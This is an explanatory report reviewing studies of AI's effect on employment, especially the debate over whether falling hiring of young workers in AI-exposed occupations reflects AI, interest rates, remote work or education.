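Kolko considers the research on AI and jobs inconclusive, partly because the many measures of exposure and use do not fully agree. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on exposure but low on current use. Because office and administrative employment has been falling, a researcher who counts clerical workers as highly exposed will tend to find that exposed jobs are shrinking, while one who ranks jobs by use may not.

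Kolko describes a 2025 study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who used the CPS and found that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations, the opposite of Kaymak's result. They got broadly the same result with several exposure measures, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Many can be done from home, and many are at companies that overhired during the pandemic. Kolko cites Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better than AI did.

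Kolko doubts reassuring results as well as alarming ones. He argues that lasting effects from such a new technology would take years to appear in the data, and that AI is improving so quickly that even a solid finding about today's models may soon be out of date.

### Evidence from employers

Another approach is to compare firms and workers that use AI with those that do not, rather than relying on exposure scores to estimate use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, using data from Denmark, where hiring and firing costs are about as low as in the United States. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering 11 highly exposed occupations such as accountants, software developers, office clerks and lawyers, and linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours.

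Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had the same average earnings and hours as similar workers who did not. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use created and destroyed jobs at the same rates as other workplaces. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but the firms adopting AI did not account for the decline.

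Work did change inside these firms. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output, compared with 8% at workplaces that did not promote it. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job, which is consistent with the optimistic view Stanton described.

This is strong evidence against large early effects, but the records end in December 2024, and the study covers chatbots rather than the agents that companies have adopted since. The comparison could also miss an effect that spread to all firms. For instance, if a company without AI stopped hiring because it expected to buy AI soon, it would look much like a company that already had it.

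The Census Bureau found a similar result for a later period when it asked American businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the answers were almost the same. But these are percentages of businesses, not workers, so a few very large employers could cut many jobs without changing the percentages much.

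Finance chiefs expected somewhat larger effects. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in late 2025. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers implied that AI would reduce employment by just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000). About three quarters of the expected losses were in finance and high-skill services. Large firms expected to cut jobs, while small firms expected to add a few.

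Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, reported that 44% of the executives planned AI-related job cuts. In the May version of the paper, 44% described some roles or responsibilities that AI would replace, which is not the same as planning to cut staff. The "9x" in the headline comes from comparing the 502,000 jobs with about 55,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025. These two figures measure different things because firms can also shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled.

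Even so, the executives expected AI to start reducing white-collar employment, mostly in the kinds of firm where Farley's forecast would have to come true first. They also expected the share of their staff in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. John Graham, a co-author of the paper, would not predict job losses that far ahead.

### The missing white-collar jobs

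The strongest sign of a wider change came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That left about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019.

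The researchers' definition of white-collar work covers less than half as many people as the CPS group of managers and professionals, so the fall they found is compatible with the slight rise in that group over the past year. The fall is also slow, at about 2% in three and a half years, and the figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that earlier growth would have continued.

Like Kaymak, the researchers traced the decline to weak hiring. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," they wrote. They suspect AI but say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. AI is a poor explanation for the start of the decline. In September 2023, five months after white-collar employment began to fall, only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they were using AI to produce goods or services. That figure had risen to about 10% by late 2025,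 so AI is a more plausible explanation for why hiring has stayed weak.

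## Are young workers in AI-exposed jobs losing out?

Young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI are falling behind young people in other occupations, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The main evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of ADP payroll records that was first published in August 2025 and has since been revised. The title compares young workers to the canaries that warned miners of poisonous gas, because the researchers suspect that AI is affecting young workers first.

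### The payroll study

ADP runs the payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues use only the records of firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Because the firms stay the same, the results don't change when ADP gains or loses a client.

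They take exposure scores from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate how far language models could take on or speed up each occupation's tasks. Then they sort the occupations into quintiles. Cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed quintile, nurses and truck drivers in the middle one, and software developers and customer service representatives in the most exposed. Each quintile has the same number of occupations, but not the same number of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, the least exposed quintile had 6.4% of the sample's jobs in November 2022 and the most exposed had 38.3%.

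The researchers follow six age groups within each quintile. They compare young workers across quintiles and use older workers in the same occupations as a second check, because a general fall in demand for software, for example, should hurt older workers too.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups started with 100 jobs, the exposed group now has 89 and the other has 110. The shortfall is

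1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

This is a relative decline, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%.

### From 13% to 19%

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave a headline figure of 13% when first published, 16% in its November 2025 version and 19% in August 2026. The 19% is not directly comparable with the earlier figures because the researchers changed the measure. The 13% and 16% come from regressions that compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of a firm growing or shrinking as a whole. The 19% is the simple comparison above. On that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew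 by four percentage points in eleven months.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen prefer the new measure because it requires no modelling choices, but it also controls for less. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) acknowledges that their within-firm estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. Those estimates still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms the researchers include.

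The decline has continued. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of year-over-year decline. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat, so the gap between the two groups widened that year entirely because of the fall in highly exposed jobs.

### Hiring, automation and pay

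Since 2022, hiring and separations have slowed for every age group. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while separations fell at least as much. Most young people who already had these jobs were therefore no more likely to leave them than before, and those losing out were mainly people trying to get hired.

Data on job advertisements point the same way. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found tentative signs of higher layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

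The decline is concentrated in occupations where AI automates work. The researchers used Anthropic's data on Claude to measure how much of each occupation's AI use automated work and how much complemented it, then included both measures and overall use in one regression. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points for 26- to 30-year-olds and under 1 point for workers over 40. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations with more complementary use.

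This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why high interest rates or remote work would do the most harm in jobs where people use Claude for automation. It is still a correlation, and it is based on one company's users. But the researchers got a similar result for young workers, about 8 points, with Anthropic's later data.

They suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for education.

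Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries followed similar paths across age groups and quintiles of AI exposure, and starting pay for young workers had no clear relationship with exposure. This is a little surprising, since weaker demand for a group of workers would normally reduce their pay. But employers may be slow to cut salaries, and base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

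*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with the flat salaries in the ADP data, because a firm can keep its starting salary the same while hiring fewer people, and the graduates it turns away can take lower-paid jobs elsewhere.

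### Interest rates and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet, the economists who blame rising interest rates rather than AI, both work at Google, which sells AI. They therefore have a stake in the question, but their objections are serious. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), they point out that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Businesses had been able to build ChatGPT into their own software only since that March, and OpenAI did not launch a corporate version until August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of large firms were using AI to produce goods or services.

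Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates at the fastest pace in forty years. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile were in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these industries are especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. They also found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which would be hard to explain if AI were replacing only junior workers.

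They argue that a general hiring slowdown would seem to hurt only the young. Imagine an occupation with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, in which nobody is hired or laid off for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, but no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group falls from 400 workers to 300. The 26–30 group loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it stays at 500. The youngest group shrinks by a quarter even though employers treated every age alike. If hiring slowed most in AI-exposed occupations, for whatever reason, this effect would produce the pattern in the payroll data.

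The Stanford researchers replied in February 2026 in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Both sides rely on research by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that interest rate rises hurt workers more if their tasks are easy to automate. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used its data on individual occupations and found that jobs exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

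That reply is inconclusive because the data predate 2020 and mostly reflect how interest rates affect goods-producing industries, so they may not show how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs. A better argument against the interest rate explanation is that the gap kept growing through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

The researchers partly conceded the point about timing. When they controlled for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. AI is a more believable cause of the later decline, since more firms were using it by then. But the 19% figure covers the whole period since November 2022, so it probably overstates AI's effect.

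The researchers answered the ageing argument in the August 2026 version. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group faster in those jobs. But they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where entry patterns differ less between more and less exposed jobs. The sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and its results are volatile.

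### Technology firms, remote work and education

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which could explain much of the gap. The researchers tested this by leaving out computer occupations, which hardly changed the result, and then technology firms, which shrank it only slightly.

They tested other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed quintiles and adding controls. This comparison differs from the one behind the 19% and uses firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

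| Control added | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 | 9 to 25 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and college degrees together | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

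Only education makes a large difference, cutting the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In the larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, it cuts the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is not statistically different from zero.

The lower figure is the better estimate if pandemic school closures left recent graduates less well prepared, or if demand for graduates weakened for other reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the two figures as a range. They also found that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so problems with college education cannot be the whole explanation.

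Studies disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and employment. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found that exposure to AI predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the different data sources explain the disagreement.

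They also concede that the two groups were diverging before ChatGPT appeared. Early in the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. They lost that advantage by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points behind. If the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic, it should have ended in 2022, but it could still reflect some other lasting change, such as remote work.

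### Evidence from outside ADP

The gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in the ADP data for the same period was 13.2 points. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the firms in the main sample expanded their workforces by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate. Some of the jobs missing from these firms may have moved to smaller or newer firms.

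The two sources' results are much closer for professional, information and financial services, the industries most relevant to Farley's forecast. There the gap was 21.3 points in the national survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. The survey estimate is imprecise, with a range from 7 to 35 points, but it makes the payroll result harder to dismiss as a quirk of ADP's clients. Most of the difference between the sources is in education, health and public administration, and changes to the survey's population weights may explain some of it.

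Government employment records also support the basic pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, grouped jobs by industry and state. In the groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Tucker estimated that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment but found no evidence that they explained the sudden fall in hiring.

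These records don't list occupations, so an industry's score covers both its programmers and its receptionists. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. The drop confirms that something changed, but its timing makes Iscenko and Curto Millet's question harder to answer, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Some may, however, have stopped hiring because they expected to reorganise later.

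Unemployment figures are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) examines Current Population Survey data from June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. It finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. It finds the same when it also counts people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment had risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, which it takes as a sign that AI is probably not the main cause.

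But a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and the Census Bureau's findings on graduates' earnings suggest that some are taking jobs like this.

Findings from other countries are mixed. Researchers found a similar fall in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in Britain, beginning in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard did not find that firms adopting AI were responsible for the decline.

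### Why total employment has held up

Like the Yale Budget Lab, which found little disruption overall, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no widespread job losses in their payroll study. Across all ages, employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed quintile it grew by about 4%.

Young workers are too small a group to change those totals much. They make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022. An 11% fall in that group therefore removes at most

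0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6% of all jobs in the sample.

The age group's share is 7.4% on the dashboard, which reduces the loss to about 0.5%. If these jobs had grown by 10%, as jobs in less exposed occupations did, the sample would have about 0.9% more jobs than it does. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a survey of the whole workforce, and it is what Kinder meant by a stove fire in the kitchen.

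The losses could still spread to older workers without any layoffs. In July 2026, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was down 2.1% from a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed, according to Richardson. Part of this gap may come from earlier weak hiring, because people whom firms did not hire at 23 in 2023 turned 26 in 2026. Unless those people enter these occupations later, the gap will appear in older age groups as they age.
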